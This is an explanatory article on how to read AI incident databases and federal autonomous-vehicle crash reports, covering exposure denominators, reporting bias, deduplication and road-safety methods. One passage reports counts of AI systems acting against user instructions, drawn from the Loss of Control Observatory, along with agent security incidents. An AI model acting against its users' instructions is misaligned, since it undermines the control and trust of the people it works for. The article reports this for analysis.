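# Reading AI incident records: exposure, fault labels and fair comparisons

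## Counts, rates and risk: what an incident record measures

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or in which someone alleges that it did. Examples include a driverless car hitting a cyclist, a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, and a false face-recognition match putting an innocent person in jail. Volunteers and research groups run public databases of incidents, regulators keep files of mandatory reports, and AI companies keep their own logs. People cite the totals as evidence of how dangerous AI is. Road-safety researchers have spent decades working out how to estimate risk from crash reports, and many of their methods carry over to AI, some better than others.

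The best-known count of AI incidents comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news stories. It holds 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. Until 2022, the annual figure had stayed under 100. AI may have done more harm in 2025, but the same rise would appear if AI systems had become safer per use while many more people used them, or if only the number of journalists covering the subject had grown. In a business survey in the same Stanford report, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both years, although those that had any tended to have more of them in 2025.

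A rate of harm is the number of harms divided by the number of opportunities for harm. An incident count leaves out the second number, the denominator. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, discusses this gap in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026). If reported harms double in a year, he points out, systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or use may have doubled. These explanations call for different responses, and nobody can tell them apart using the count alone.

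### Three factors behind every count

The argument is easier to handle as a multiplication:

**recorded events = exposure × events per unit of exposure × probability that an event is recorded**

The number of recorded incidents depends on exposure, the event rate and the share of real events that are recorded. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven, conversations held or agent tasks run. The event rate, or events per unit of exposure, is roughly what people mean when they ask how dangerous a system is. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) also point out that raw counts conflate these three factors. Santoro's four explanations fit as well, since better detection and better reporting both raise the share of events recorded.

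Suppose people hold a million conversations with a hypothetical chatbot in its first year. One conversation in a thousand goes wrong and causes harm, and one in ten of these harmful events is recorded in a database. The database therefore contains 100 of that year's 1,000 harmful events. For the next year, it contains 200.

| | Conversations | Harmful events per 1,000 | Share recorded | Events that happened | Events recorded |
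|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 1 million | 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Year two, use doubled | 2 million | 1 | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
| Year two, danger doubled | 1 million | 2 | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
| Year two, reporting doubled | 1 million | 1 | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Year two, use quadrupled and danger halved | 4 million | 0.5 | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |

If danger doubled, something is wrong with the system and its developer should find out what. If use doubled, each conversation is as safe as before, but twice as many people come to harm, which still matters to a health service. If reporting doubled, nobody is worse off. In the last row, the developer has made the system much safer, but the record looks just as bad as in the other rows.

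A reader can find the trend in danger without the full table by dividing the growth in the count by the growth in use and by any change in the share recorded. The AI Incident Database's count grew by a factor of 1.55 in 2025, so if AI use grew by more than 55% and recording habits held steady, harm per use fell. But "AI use" as a whole has no agreed unit, and recording habits probably changed.

The Loss of Control Observatory is a British project that collects users' posts on X about AI systems acting against instructions. It logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice June's total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, includes the Observatory's caution that its figures depend on how widespread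 AI tools are and how willing users are to talk about problems. Use seldom doubles within a month, so the likelier explanations are more misbehaviour per task or more posting about it. The share of cases with serious consequences also grew. This is slight evidence against a pure reporting effect, since people who have just started posting would presumably add mostly minor cases. The larger share could also mean that users had begun to give their agents riskier work.

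Mengesha and colleagues show how far a count and a rate can diverge. They asked how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users turn to them for support. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025 (or six, excluding safety tests and composite stories). Using OpenAI's published figures and web traffic data, they estimated that 2.4 million of about 4 million such conversations went badly in 2024, and 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third, even though the number of bad conversations rose by two-thirds and the database entries multiplied. These estimates are uncertain because they apply one company's figures to the whole market. The team's own simulation gave only 59% weight to the interpretation that use rose while danger per use fell, and most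 of the remaining weight went to "cannot tell".

### Terms from road statistics

A few statistical terms recur in this field, and one invented example can illustrate them all. Suppose drinking drivers in a town made 1,000 trips and crashed on 20, while sober drivers made 1,000 trips and crashed on 5.

The *count* is 25 crashes. A *rate* is a count divided by exposure, here 20 crashes per 1,000 trips for drinking drivers and 5 per 1,000 for sober drivers. The *relative risk* is the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other, which is 4 for drinking drivers compared with sober drivers.

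An *odds ratio* makes the same comparison using odds, the number of trips that ended in a crash divided by the number that did not. The odds are 20 to 980 for drinking drivers and 5 to 995 for sober ones, so the odds ratio is 4.06. When events are rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk. Road researchers also value the odds ratio because they can estimate it without knowing the total number of trips. Suppose a researcher has all 25 crashes but only a random tenth of the uneventful trips. The odds become 20 to 98 and 5 to 99.5, and the ratio is still 4.06. Methods for estimating risk without mileage rely heavily on this property.

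With only twenty-five crashes, another year might have gone differently. A 95% *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For the town's relative risk, the interval is about 1.5 to 10.6. The AI Incident Database's rise from 233 to 362 incidents is a ratio with an interval of about 1.3 to 1.8, if incidents occur independently of one another. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the rise, but the interval doesn't account for changes in use or reporting.

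*Confounding* is the mixing of one cause's effect with that of another cause that tends to occur with it. If the town's drinkers drive mostly at night, and night driving is dangerous for sober people too, then part of that fourfold risk comes from driving at night. The usual remedy is to compare drinkers' night trips with sober drivers' night trips.

### Three public records

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020 and is run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. It defines an incident broadly, as any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. Anyone may submit a case, and human editors decide what goes in. By September 2026, the numbering on its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached 1,697. The site's leaderboard credits a single editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents,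 so the probability that an event is recorded depends partly on one person's working hours. Editors also add old cases, so totals for past years keep changing. In September 2026, for example, they added a Kansas police case that had made the news in 2022.

The **OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor**, run by an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses language models to sort clusters of news articles from a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Both draw largely on news about the same world, so most of the sixfold difference in incidents must come from how each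 one finds, admits and groups its stories.

The OECD notes on the monitor's front page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Dividing by the total volume of AI news therefore reverses the trend, but that volume is a doubtful proxy for the amount of AI use. The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* stays within what such data can support by treating them as shares of media coverage across 14 themes.

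Crash reports under the **Standing General Order** are a different kind of record because the law requires them. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which automation was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* distinguishes automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving under set conditions, from Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human keeps watch. A Level 2 crash is reportable only if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag opens, or the car hits a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. The reporting threshold (the severity above which an event must be reported) is lower for automated driving systems and includes tow-aways and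 some property damage, so comparing the two raw totals means very little.

Santoro considers autonomous vehicles the one AI domain where the denominator problem largely does not exist, because miles can be counted. That is a fair description of the industry but too generous about the federal record, because NHTSA does not require companies to submit their mileage or fleet size. The agency warns that it has not adjusted the counts for exposure, and that a manufacturer with better telemetry may report more crashes just because it learns of more of them. Companies may also request confidentiality for parts of a report, including the narrative. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in the filings and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted records.

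Mengesha and colleagues estimated the missing mileage from trade-association figures and Waymo's announcements. Recorded crashes for automated driving systems nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million. The crash rate therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

But the third factor changed too, because NHTSA revised the terms of the order in June 2025. According to NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the old version covered every crash of an automated driving system. The new one excludes minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one and the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000, and it eliminates most duplicate reports. Both changes lower the count without making any car safer, and the calculation doesn't adjust for them. If the miles were spread evenly over 2025, the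 new terms would have had to remove about three-quarters of the reports after mid-June to account for the whole fall in the rate, or a somewhat smaller share if more of the miles came late in the year. A $1,000 threshold seems unlikely to remove that many, so some of the improvement is probably real, but 42% is an unreliable estimate of its size.

### Road safety as a model, and its limits

The founders of the AI Incident Database had transport in mind from the start, and its site names the US aviation regulator's records and the national file of fatal road crashes as models. Aviation is the success story, with deaths per passenger mile down 81-fold since 1970, according to the database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*. Road crashes are the closer statistical match for AI incidents because they are common enough to compare in bulk, whereas investigators can take air disasters one at a time.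 Researchers have also argued for decades over how to measure driving, and drivers, police and insurers dispute who is at fault in a crash, much as people do with AI. When xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, shortly after an update that relaxed its filters, the company described a failure of content controls, while critics, as Stanford HAI recounts, blamed the decision to weaken them.

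The comparison with crashes is weaker where harm is diffuse. A crash has a time, a place and visible damage. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that marks down everyone in certain postcodes. No single applicant can show the harm, no reporter writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model. Such a model may harm thousands of people without producing an event that an incident record can count.

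The comparison with driving risk per mile is weaker still when a user intends the harm. Very few drivers mean to crash, so risk builds up more or less passively with the miles. Fraudsters and hackers choose their targets, don't disclose their activity, and leave no report when they fail. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on AI-assisted attacks on large financial firms and on deepfake scams, and could not classify the trend in either case. The tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 80 attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November, with a warning that these figures reflect what was noticed and written up. The natural denominator would be the number of attempted attacks, which nobody knows.

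The public never hears of some events. In September 2026, the AI critic Gary Marcus relayed an Axios story about tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI agents, at OpenAI and elsewhere (*AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, 2026). He wrote that most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Many would therefore fall outside a database of harms and near harms. But if even one in ten belonged there, that tenth alone would outnumber everything the AI Incident Database had logged by that month.

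## How events enter an incident record

A harmful event must pass through several steps to enter an incident record. Someone must notice the harm, connect it with an AI system and tell somebody else. An editor or analyst then decides whether the event meets the definition, checks that it isn't already recorded, and fills in fields such as date and severity. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a news-based database as six successive filters whose biases multiply. If each filter let through half of the events that reached it, 1 event in 64 would enter the database.

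### Noticing and reporting

When a driverless car scrapes a parked van at walking pace, its sensors can register the contact and its operator has a duty to report it. California has required such reports from companies testing automated cars since 2014, however minor the damage, and until June 2025 the federal Standing General Order also covered any physical contact. A human driver who scrapes the same van need not tell the police in California or Texas unless the damage reaches about $1,000 (in Arizona, $300), and many drivers don't report it even then. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), cites an estimate that US drivers leave over half of all crashes unreported, and about a third of crashes with injuries. A comparison of raw totals therefore counts nearly every scrape by a driverless car but fewer than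 half of human drivers' crashes.

Harm from a chatbot or a scoring algorithm is much easier to miss, and no regulator collects reports of most of it. The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in articles. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors come across a story and submit it, though some run searches or keyword alerts. An event is most likely to enter the database if it is sudden and strange, obviously involves AI, and happens to an English speaker who complains in public.

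Atherton and McGregor (2026) also expect wealthy countries and prominent companies to be over-represented. Their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, the manual for the database's editors, warns researchers that a country or industry with no entries may still have many incidents.

Reports also arrive late. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an average gap of 170 days between an autonomous vehicle incident and the reports about it. For deepfakes since 2021, the median gap was one day, but a few late reports raised the mean to 17. The latest months in any such series therefore show fewer incidents than occurred. Epidemiologists correct for this by "nowcasting". If half of all cases are usually reported within a month, ten cases from last month suggest a true total of about twenty. Abraham and colleagues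 multiplied their newest month of deepfake incidents by as much as five, so up to four-fifths of that month's estimate is extrapolated.

### A news-based record against a regulator's

Autonomous vehicles offer a rare chance to check how media selection affects incident counts. Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database's 75 entries on such vehicles, which are based on 565 media reports, with 793 collision reports that companies had to file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. They made the comparison month by month. If news coverage followed the crashes, the two series would rise and fall together.

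The two monthly series hardly moved together. Their correlation was 0.123, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Shifting the database series to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to 0.199 at best, with a two-month delay, which was still within the range of chance. If the months are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the unshifted correlation runs from about −0.09 to 0.33, so a strong relationship is very unlikely.

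The team then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", using the level and recent trend of each series separately. The two records put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses the improvement on chance as a fraction of the greatest possible improvement:

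**kappa = (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062**

A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement, so 0.062 is close to nothing.

The published account describes the overlap as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74 months. The calculation probably used 85 months and the dates are wrong, because the reported agreement of 15.3% matches 13 months out of 85 but no whole number of months out of 74.

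The phase test also made agreement impossible in 46 of the 85 months. The database had no entry in those months, which put them in the phase "no evidenced occurrence", whereas the regulator's series had at least one company-reported collision every month. In the other 39 months, the records matched 13 times. The two records also differ in scope. The database's 75 entries include allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software, and a case in which the navigation app Waze directed drivers towards wildfires. These differences explain some of the disagreement, but the correlation is still too weak for the monthly number of entries to substitute for the number of collisions.

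Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, suspended its driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Its collision reports to the state then fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But in the AI Incident Database, the average for autonomous vehicles was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, as coverage surged, though the rise was small enough to be due to chance.

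California also publishes test mileage, so Abraham and colleagues could calculate the number of database entries per million miles. From December 2020 to November 2024, they had 39 entries and 23.4 million miles. The number of entries stayed flat while the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, and they concluded that growing deployment, rather than growing danger, explained the incident counts. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If there were no real trend, a slope at least that steep would occur about 27% of the time. The conclusion may be right, but 39 entries are too few to establish it, and they came from several states while the miles came only from California.

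### Deciding what counts

After a report arrives, editors judge whether it describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor tell them to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. To assess the causal role, they suggest asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Their rules normally exclude failed benchmarks, laboratory demonstrations of an attack, and wrong answers that nobody relied on. They also exclude chatbot outages, even those that draw thousands of complaints, unless the consequences were serious.

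An event counts as near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because then a built-in safeguard worked. This distinction makes sense for an archive of things that went wrong, but it hides how often safeguards were needed, which a safety engineer would badly want to know.

Two years after the database opened, its editors had a backlog of reports that did not qualify as incidents but still seemed worth keeping, according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022). The paper proposed filing a hazard that had not yet produced an event as an "issue". A "variant" is a new event in which a known system causes similar harm for similar reasons. Variants save editors from writing up the same failure repeatedly, but they also hold down the incident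 count when one popular product keeps harming people in the same way.

Editors may depart from these defaults, and careful people can disagree about a case. Sean McGregor, who directs the non-profit behind the database, told a government workshop in May 2026 that its 6,173 reports so far had involved "6,173 debates" (McGregor 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*).

### Cleaning the federal crash reports

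Companies had to file federal reports on almost every crash, so the sorting happens after filing. Teoh and colleagues sorted reports from July 2021 to December 2024 by hand for vehicles designed to drive themselves without human supervision.

| Stage | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the federal files | – | 1,692 |
| Merge duplicates | 715 | 977 |
| Drop events off public roads, events that were not crashes, and crashes with the automation off | 239 | 738 |
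| Drop cases with too little narrative to judge | 2 | 736 |
| Keep crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to police | 577 | 159 |

Fewer than one record in ten remained by the last row. Most of the duplicates arose because companies filed updates as they learned more, and because the order sometimes required two companies to report crashes involving the same car. General Motors and Cruise both reported every Cruise crash. Transdev, the contractor that handled Waymo's test drivers, and Waymo both reported crashes in supervised driving. Ranking companies by raw records would therefore have at least doubled Cruise's total and made Waymo's supervised cars look worse compared with its driverless ones.

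Teoh and colleagues at IIHS criticize the federal identifier for linking reports of the same incident because it works by company rather than by crash. Jang (2026) disputes this in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a later study of the same source. Jang found that the identifier already joined 149 groups of Cruise and General Motors reports and 139 groups from Waymo and Transdev. Among 2,668 incidents, only five pairs still needed merging. If Jang is right, removing duplicates takes much less work than the IIHS team found.

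The next step removed 239 of the 977 incidents because a police record of human crashes would rarely contain events like them. Of the 977, 88 happened off public roads, in places such as parking garages and hotel driveways. In 76, the event was not really a crash, such as when a parking gate's arm came down on a car or a car ran over small debris. In 107, a human was driving. These three figures add up to more than 239 because some incidents belonged to more than one group.

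In the last step, the researchers read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and didn't belong to a well-known company. They did not simply use repair costs as the test, because a light knock can ruin an expensive sensor. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, together 22% of the 736. The share was 72% for side-on "T-bone" crashes and 7% for crashes while reversing. Their finding that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers depends on this judgement. If they had compared all 736 crashes with police records, the automated vehicles' crash count would have been 4.6 times as high.

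Asking whether people would have reported a crash accounts for both the legal reporting threshold and people's failure to report, but the answer is a guess about how people behave. Of the 75 crashes with a known injury, the researchers thought 41 were reportable or might be. By their judgment, people would not have reported the other 45%, whereas about a third of injury crashes actually go unreported. The injuries in the federal files may be less severe than those in ordinary crashes, or the researchers may have been slightly too ready to judge crashes unreportable.

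The researchers checked their labels by looking for signs of police involvement, such as a note that officers were investigating. These signs appeared in 16% of the crashes they had marked as unreportable, 42% of the maybes and 68% of the reportable ones. The rise supports their labels. They also inferred that the true level of reporting might be lower than 22%. But the unreportable group is so large that its 16% amounts to about 92 crashes. Across all three groups, about 180 crashes showed signs of police involvement, more than the 159 the researchers kept. Some officers may have come only because a stalled robotaxi was blocking the street. Even so, 22% is probably a less conservative estimate than the researchers suggest.

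Teoh and colleagues call this kind of reading unsustainable as fleets grow. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to do it, with written rules for what makes a crash reportable. On a set restricted to match the one Teoh and colleagues used, the model marked 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable. Its classifications were sensitive to real triggers such as an injury or an air bag, but they also changed about 18% of the time when irrelevant parts of a narrative were altered.

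Jang started with 3,773 filings up to August 2026 and, after cleaning them, counted 2,450 crashes in scope. For 2021 to 2024, Jang counted 828 crashes and the IIHS team counted 736. One likely reason is that Jang kept crashes when the narrative left their eligibility unclear. Neither total is wrong, but the 12% gap between two careful readings of the same file is as large as many of the yearly changes that people try to explain.

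### One entry, one victim or thousands

Unlike a row in the cleaned federal files, which stands for one crash, a row in a news-based database can stand for almost any number of events. Mengesha and colleagues found two self-harm entries for 2024 in the AI Incident Database, each about one person's suicide. They also found twelve for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, according to estimates from the language model they used to read the entries.

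Three of the twelve entries were composites, and two of those account for nearly the whole increase. One came from OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The other was an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms on several platforms. OpenAI's statement is mainly about people in distress, many of whom may have received a good answer, so it is closer to a measure of exposure than of harm. From the same rows, one analyst could report a sixfold rise in entries and another at least a five-thousandfold rise in harms.

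The OECD's monitor had the same problem on a larger scale. A search there returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the team removed composites and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor groups articles within a moving window of four days, so it can count a report that appears weeks later as a new incident. A death that leads to a lawsuit, a hearing and a settlement may enter several times, while one that the family keeps private enters once or not at all.

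The AI Incident Database normally adds a later lawsuit or regulator's finding to the existing entry as another report. In October 2025 the database had about 5,300 reports for 1,200 incidents. The autonomous-vehicle entries that Abraham and colleagues studied had an average of 7.5 reports and the deepfake entries 3.8, so counting reports instead of incidents would give each vehicle incident about twice the weight of a deepfake incident. One episode can still count as two incidents. Atherton and McGregor allow separate entries for a disinformation campaign and a single fake video within it, if each entry is useful on its own.

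Sometimes there is no satisfactory way to divide events into incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database treats the scandal as one incident, though each family's case could be a separate one. Another entry covers a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents.

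Some incidents are hard to date. Nobody knows exactly when the Dutch algorithm came into use, and the harm continued after officials had placed children in foster care. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the event or of the first harm if they can establish it. Otherwise, editors should use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, and an article's publication date only as a last resort. A graph of incidents by year therefore mixes dates of harm with dates of lawsuits, investigations and articles.

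### Coding the details

Coding means turning a story into fields that a computer can count. Whether a vehicle was towed is easy to code as yes or no, but it is probably a poor measure of how serious an automated car's crash was. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. Jang argues that if damage explained the tows, the other vehicle would be towed more often, since the automated car is usually standing still when another vehicle hits it. The better explanation is that fleet operators collect any car that cannot resume driving itself. A knocked sensor may be enough to require a tow, even though a human owner could have driven home with similar damage.

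Severity statistics depend heavily on whose tows are counted. Jang counted a crash as severe if it caused at least a minor visible injury, set off an air bag or led to a tow, which made 1,052 of the 2,450 crashes severe. When only tows of the other party's vehicle counted, the number fell to 384. With all tows included, reversing crashes made up 10.3 times as large a share of severe driverless crashes as of crashes in a national sample of police reports. Under the stricter rule, no reversing crashes counted as severe. Sideswipes between vehicles going the same way fell from 2.2 times their share in the national sample to about a third of it.

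Companies can also interpret the same field differently. For a car with nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver, while Cruise listed a remote operator. Counting only crashes marked "none" as driverless gives 456 for 2021 to 2024, 455 of them Waymo's. Including those with a remote operator adds 120. Jang reports results for both definitions, since a remote operator might have been steering.

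The companies also write the narratives. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all of them, and some were fully redacted. Jang compared the narratives with the separate data fields in the same filings. The narrative didn't mention an air bag going off in at least 20 of the 112 crashes where the fields recorded it, or the police in at least 237 of the 512 crashes where the fields named a police agency. A researcher or language model that reads only the narratives will therefore underestimate how serious some crashes were.

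Different coders, whether volunteer or academic, interpret the same event differently. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced this disagreement but did not remove it, particularly for intangible harms. Even a consistently coded field can be wrong for a particular analysis. Abraham and colleagues wanted to weight their 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents by severity, but the rating they used, which was already attached to the database's entries, measured impact on national security. None of the incidents had the top rating of "severe", although they included two of the best-known autonomous-vehicle deaths: a Tesla driver's in 2016 and that of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. The allegations about how Tesla had described its software scored higher than either death.

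## Choosing a denominator: measures of exposure

After cleaning a record, an analyst can count the events in it. To turn that count into a rate, the analyst must also choose a unit of exposure, and this choice can determine which of two groups looks more dangerous.

### Miles, hours, trips and drivers

Road researchers can measure exposure in several units. Crashes per registered vehicle suit an insurer that charges by the car, but a taxi counts the same as a car that is seldom driven. A licensing authority can use crashes per licensed driver to estimate how many crashes to expect from a group, although some licence holders have stopped driving. Trips, hours and miles are closer measures of actual driving.

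Rolison and Moutari (2017), in *Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers*, divided the same deaths by different measures of exposure. They counted drivers killed in one-car and two-car crashes in the United States from 2002 to 2012, and estimated travel from national surveys in which people recorded one day's journeys. Here are their results for two groups of women, with the rate for women in their sixties set at 1.

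| Driver deaths | Women aged 21–29 | Women aged 70 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Per trip | 1.65 | 1.54 |
| Per hour | 1.55 | 1.64 |
| Per mile | 1.32 | 2.08 |

The younger women have a slightly higher death rate per trip, though the confidence intervals overlap, while the older women's rate is 58% higher per mile. The older women average 5.2 miles a trip and the younger women 9.0, so dividing by miles counts each of the older women's trips as less exposure. No unit of exposure removes the effect of frailty, because older drivers are more likely than younger ones to die in a similar crash.

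Rolison and Moutari propose a further measure, which they call risk-exposure density:

**density = (minutes driven ÷ miles driven) × number of trips**

The rationale for the density measure is that slow, short trips mostly take place on urban streets, where there are more junctions and so more chances to collide. Men aged 70 and over take 2.26 minutes per mile and make 813 trips a year. Multiplying the two gives a density of about 1,840, compared with about 1,560 for men in their sixties. The older men's death rate is 73% higher than the younger group's per mile, but only 9% higher per unit of density. However, doubling the distance of every trip at the same speed leaves a driver's density unchanged, so the formula assumes the extra miles add no risk. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the choice of unit matters than that driving in old age is safe.

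The choice of unit sometimes matters much less. *Behavioural culpability for traffic accidents* (Dorn and af Wåhlberg, 2018) cites earlier studies in which miles and hours gave similar estimates of crash risk, with hours slightly more closely related to crashes. Comparing two groups of drivers per mile gives a different result from comparing them per hour only if their average speeds differ.

### Why crashes need not rise in proportion to distance

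Dividing crashes by miles makes a fair comparison if someone who drives twice as far has twice as many crashes, other things being equal, but real drivers don't follow this pattern. In *Towards a general theory of the relationship between exposure and risk*, Elvik (2014) works through figures for drivers aged 26 to 40 from a Finnish survey by Hakamies-Blomqvist and colleagues.

| Average distance per year | Crashes per million km | Chance of at least one crash in a year |
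|---|---|---|
| 1,272 km | 72.4 | 8.8% |
| 8,497 km | 14.7 | 11.7% |
| 25,536 km | 5.8 | 13.8% |

The drivers in the last row cover 20 times the distance of those in the first but have only 1.6 times as many crashes. Drivers in the first row are the least likely to crash in a given year, but per kilometre they look twelve times as dangerous as drivers in the last row, who are the most likely to crash. Elvik fitted a curve to this survey and three others, and on that curve a driver who covers twice the distance has about 25% more crashes.

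Older people tend to drive less, which alone makes their crash rate per kilometre look worse. Hakamies-Blomqvist and colleagues named this the **low-mileage bias**. When they compared drivers over 65 with younger drivers who covered similar distances, the older group's extra risk disappeared. A later survey of 47,502 Dutch drivers gave much the same result. When drivers were matched for distance, most of those over 75 were safer than other age groups. About a tenth of the older drivers drove very little and had a higher rate, but the difference could have been due to chance.

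Janke (1991) had already warned California's licensing authority about this in *Accidents, Mileage, and the Exaggeration of Risk*. People who drive a lot do much of it on freeways, which have no oncoming traffic and require few decisions, while people who drive little drive mostly on busy streets. In Janke's figures, streets had 2.75 times as many crashes per mile as freeways. If two equally careful drivers each cover 3,000 miles a year on streets, and one also covers 9,000 miles on freeways, the driver who stays on the streets would have about half as many crashes as the other but 1.9 times as many per mile.

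However, road type probably explains only part of the bias. With Janke's ratio, the gap between two equally careful drivers is at most a factor of 2.75, when one uses only streets and the other only freeways. Streets that are worse than average could widen it, but the Finnish gap was more than twelvefold.

Critics of the low-mileage argument reply that most of these surveys relied on drivers' own estimates of how far they drove. Drivers who guess too low end up in the low-mileage group and also get inflated crash rates, so these errors alone can make low-mileage drivers look more dangerous. Elvik used random numbers to show a related problem. He generated 159 sets of cars, pedestrians and accidents, and plotted accidents per pedestrian against pedestrians per car. The risk to each pedestrian seemed to fall steeply as walking became more common, although the numbers were unrelated. More pedestrians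 lower the first ratio and raise the second, so the curve has to slope down.

The same difficulty affects a survey of 905 New Zealand drivers aged about 80 and over, reported in *A Re-Assessment of Older Drivers as a Road Safety Risk* (Langford, Koppel and colleagues, 2006). Of those who drove 20 km a week or less, 11.8% had crashed in the past two years, compared with 15.9% of those who drove over 200 km. Per kilometre, the first group's crash rate was about nine times as high. The published rates match a calculation that assumes everyone in the lowest group drove 20 km a week and everyone in the highest drove 250 km. If the lowest group had really averaged 10 km, its rate would be about eighteen times as high as the highest group's. The share of drivers who crashed varied little between groups, so the difference in rates comes almost entirely from the distances, which the drivers estimated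 themselves.

Poor health may also cause both low mileage and high risk. Langford and colleagues note that some older people drive less because they feel their driving getting worse. But poor health can't be the whole explanation, because the Finnish drivers in their twenties and thirties showed the same pattern.

The bias also seems to depend on where people live. *Are rural older drivers subject to low-mileage bias?* (Hanson and Hildebrand, 2011) reports that it may not exist among older rural drivers. Those who drove more also drove more on urban streets, so Janke's explanation would predict little or no bias. *Baseline Driving Mileage Predicts State-Reported Crashes Across 5 Years* (Tian, Freed and Ross, 2019) used state crash records rather than self-reports for 519 healthy older Americans. High-mileage drivers had more at-fault crashes than low-mileage drivers, but low- and medium-mileage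 drivers didn't differ significantly. Only 12% of the sample crashed, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

Together, the studies make a strong case against comparing crashes per mile between people who drive very different distances. They are less convincing about how much of older drivers' extra risk disappears in a fair comparison.

Ezra Hauer, an engineer at the University of Toronto, made the corresponding argument about roads. Engineers call the curve that relates a road's crashes to its traffic a safety performance function, and it is rarely a straight line. Suppose a road has 10 crashes a year with 10,000 vehicles a day, and 20 crashes with 40,000. Its crash rate per vehicle halves even though nobody has improved the road. To tell whether a new layout made the road safer, an engineer needs to know the curve as well as the amount of traffic. Qin, Ivan and colleagues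 also conclude, in *Hierarchical Bayesian Estimation of Safety Performance Functions for Two-Lane Highways*, that simple crash rates are unsuitable for comparing sites with different traffic volumes.

Hauer also showed that the unit of exposure can change which of two traffic signal designs looks safer. Some junctions give left-turning cars their own green signal before the oncoming traffic gets its green, and others give it afterwards. In his example, which Elvik retells, the later signal looks safer per left-turning car. If the denominator also includes oncoming cars, the two designs look equally safe, and if it is the product of the two flows, the earlier signal looks safer. Both flows create the opportunity for a crash, but it isn't obvious how to combine them.

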